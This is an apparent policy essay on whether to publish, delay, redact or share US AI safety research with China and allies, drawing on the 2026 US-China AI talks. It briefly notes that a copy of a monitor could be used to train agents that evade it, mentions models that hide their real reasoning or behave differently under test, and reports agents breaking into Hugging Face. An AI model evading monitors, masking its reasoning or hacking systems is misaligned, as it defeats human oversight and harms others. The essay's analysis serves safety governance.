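But defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a system that could both write and detect fake news articles. When they removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many new examples. Someone with a copy of a monitor could similarly use it to produce an agent that evades it. This is a reason to publish how a monitor works while each company keeps its own trained version private.

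Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. DeepSeek and Alibaba could find many alignment methods themselves, and a small provincial firm might be unable to use them. The main beneficiaries of publication in China would therefore probably be less advanced companies, ordinary universities and perhaps military institutes.

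Who benefits also depends on what the researchers release. An original insight most helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code most helps weaker groups, because strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights help people who cannot afford the computing needed to train a model. If American researchers published papers without code, they would slow down the weaker Chinese groups but hardly affect DeepSeek.

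Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a profession setting its own norms, but it is less useful to a government. US officials cannot make that decision for Anthropic, Britain or Tsinghua University, so it matters a great deal to them whether someone else is about to publish.

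### The risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues define cooperation as rivals pursuing a common goal, either separately or together. They identify four risks of such cooperation. It may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm. They then assess four areas of safety work for these risks.

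| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment, or a partner may hide a back door in the method |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A computing cluster for joint research | A partner may use it to build capabilities, or tamper with it |
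| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous skills | Testers may reveal secrets about weapons or networks, or ways to get more out of a model |

Some researchers think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly consist of common knowledge. Verification can limit what each side learns. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, restricted military observation flights to certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

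Sharing evaluation methods raises concern partly because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that models solved many problems much better when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A tester who explains such a technique to a rival helps the rival improve its model.

Publishing research gives people in China fewer chances to steal or sabotage anything than collaborating with them would, because readers get no access to American computers, colleagues or unreleased models. For example, sharing a computing cluster with China would be risky, while Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, apparently without much danger. But publishers cannot choose their readers or ask for anything in return.

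Bucknall and colleagues did not assess preference training or interpretability as areas for cooperation, and they did not try to measure the benefits in any area.

### Three results and four ways to release them

The choice between publishing and withholding depends on the result, so it helps to imagine three that a federal grant might pay for:

- an interpretability tool that shows when an agent's written reasoning leaves out the real cause of its decision;
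- a preference-training method that makes a model accept correction, and also makes it better at writing code;
- a test of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, with questions, practical exercises and instructions for getting the model to do its best.

**Full release** means publishing the paper, the code and the data. It suits the interpretability tool, because American companies could check and use it, and a Chinese company could use it on agents that share the internet with Americans. The tool's effect on capabilities is hard to predict, but most such work has contributed little to them. Releasing the preference-training method would immediately help both Chinese and American products. Full release would ruin the hazard test, because developers could train their models on the questions and a good score would then mean little. Some of the questions might also teach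 a reader something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test would give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

**Release with details removed** works best for the hazard test. The researchers can publish what it measures, how they checked it and how well-known models scored, but withhold the exercises. WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge, had its sensitive questions removed before release. For the interpretability tool, researchers could withhold the version they trained on a company's private model and lose little.

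Withholding details of Stanford's preference-training method would be nearly useless. Its core is a single formula, and any paper that explained the method well enough to convince another scientist would let an engineer copy it. If the researchers published only their results, nobody could check them.

**Delayed release** is the most natural choice for the preference-training method. With the probabilities in the first row of the earlier table, indefinite secrecy would keep the method from Chinese laboratories for 7.4 months on average. A six-month embargo would keep it from them for 4.3 months on average, because the method would sometimes get out early. The embargo therefore achieves more than half the delay of indefinite secrecy, and outside researchers can start checking the method after six months. It gives the United States an advantage only if American companies can use the method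 during the embargo, which means telling many engineers about it.

Companies already limit what they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic has said it generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with almost no technical detail about how it had built the model, citing competition as well as safety. These limits protect profits as much as the country, and a company could also use them to withhold findings that embarrass it.

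The federal government has less freedom than a company to delay publication. Under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, it cannot simply order a university to wait six months before publishing unclassified work. Researchers could agree to wait, but if they promised a sponsor they would, they might lose their exemption from export controls.

A delay would do little for the hazard test, because its questions would be about as dangerous in six months. Delaying the interpretability tool by about a month could be worthwhile if the tool revealed a weakness in a particular company's model. Computer security researchers often give software makers about that long to fix a flaw before announcing it.

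**Sharing with allied institutes** also suits the hazard test, because the few people who need the questions already work with secrets. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and an international network of institutes has run a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean software. Bucknall and colleagues cite early evidence that testers can evaluate a model without revealing the test data. If an institute could test a Chinese company's model this way, Americans would learn how dangerous the model was without handing over the questions.

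Allied institutes would get little from the preference-training method because they do not build commercial models. Sharing the interpretability tool only with them would exclude the companies that run most of the agents. Each institute that holds a secret also makes a leak more likely, as the table's last row shows.

### What could Washington give Beijing directly?

The two governments can also exchange information without publishing it. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that these talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks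 and vulnerabilities. Publishing American research does not give Washington that information.

The talks took a more definite form at the White House summit that ended on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The statements otherwise nearly match, with both governments promising to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

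The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has little to do with sharing research. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notifications of incidents but no cooperation on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

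Progress since September has been mostly verbal. Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the exchange of testing practices as something he expected. At the summit, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the leaders' understanding that humans should take part in military decisions.

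The United States and China kept competing around the summit between Trump and Xi. Three days before it, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said those limits were among the things that could strain relations. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

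In that climate, the preference-training method is the worst candidate for a private exchange. It would help Chinese companies compete, and VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead. Publishing a paper would usually be a faster way to share the interpretability tool than a meeting of officials. But if the tool helped each side check the other's claims about its models, joint work would be worthwhile, since neither government would trust a checking method that the other had built alone.

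Hazard testing is the most promising subject for exchange, provided that neither side shares its test questions. American and Chinese testers could compare how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they guard against models that behave differently under test, and what they do when a model fails. They would have to withhold their best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which might leave them with little to share. Even so, a Chinese tester who learned to look for a danger he had been missing could stop a model that Americans have no power to stop.
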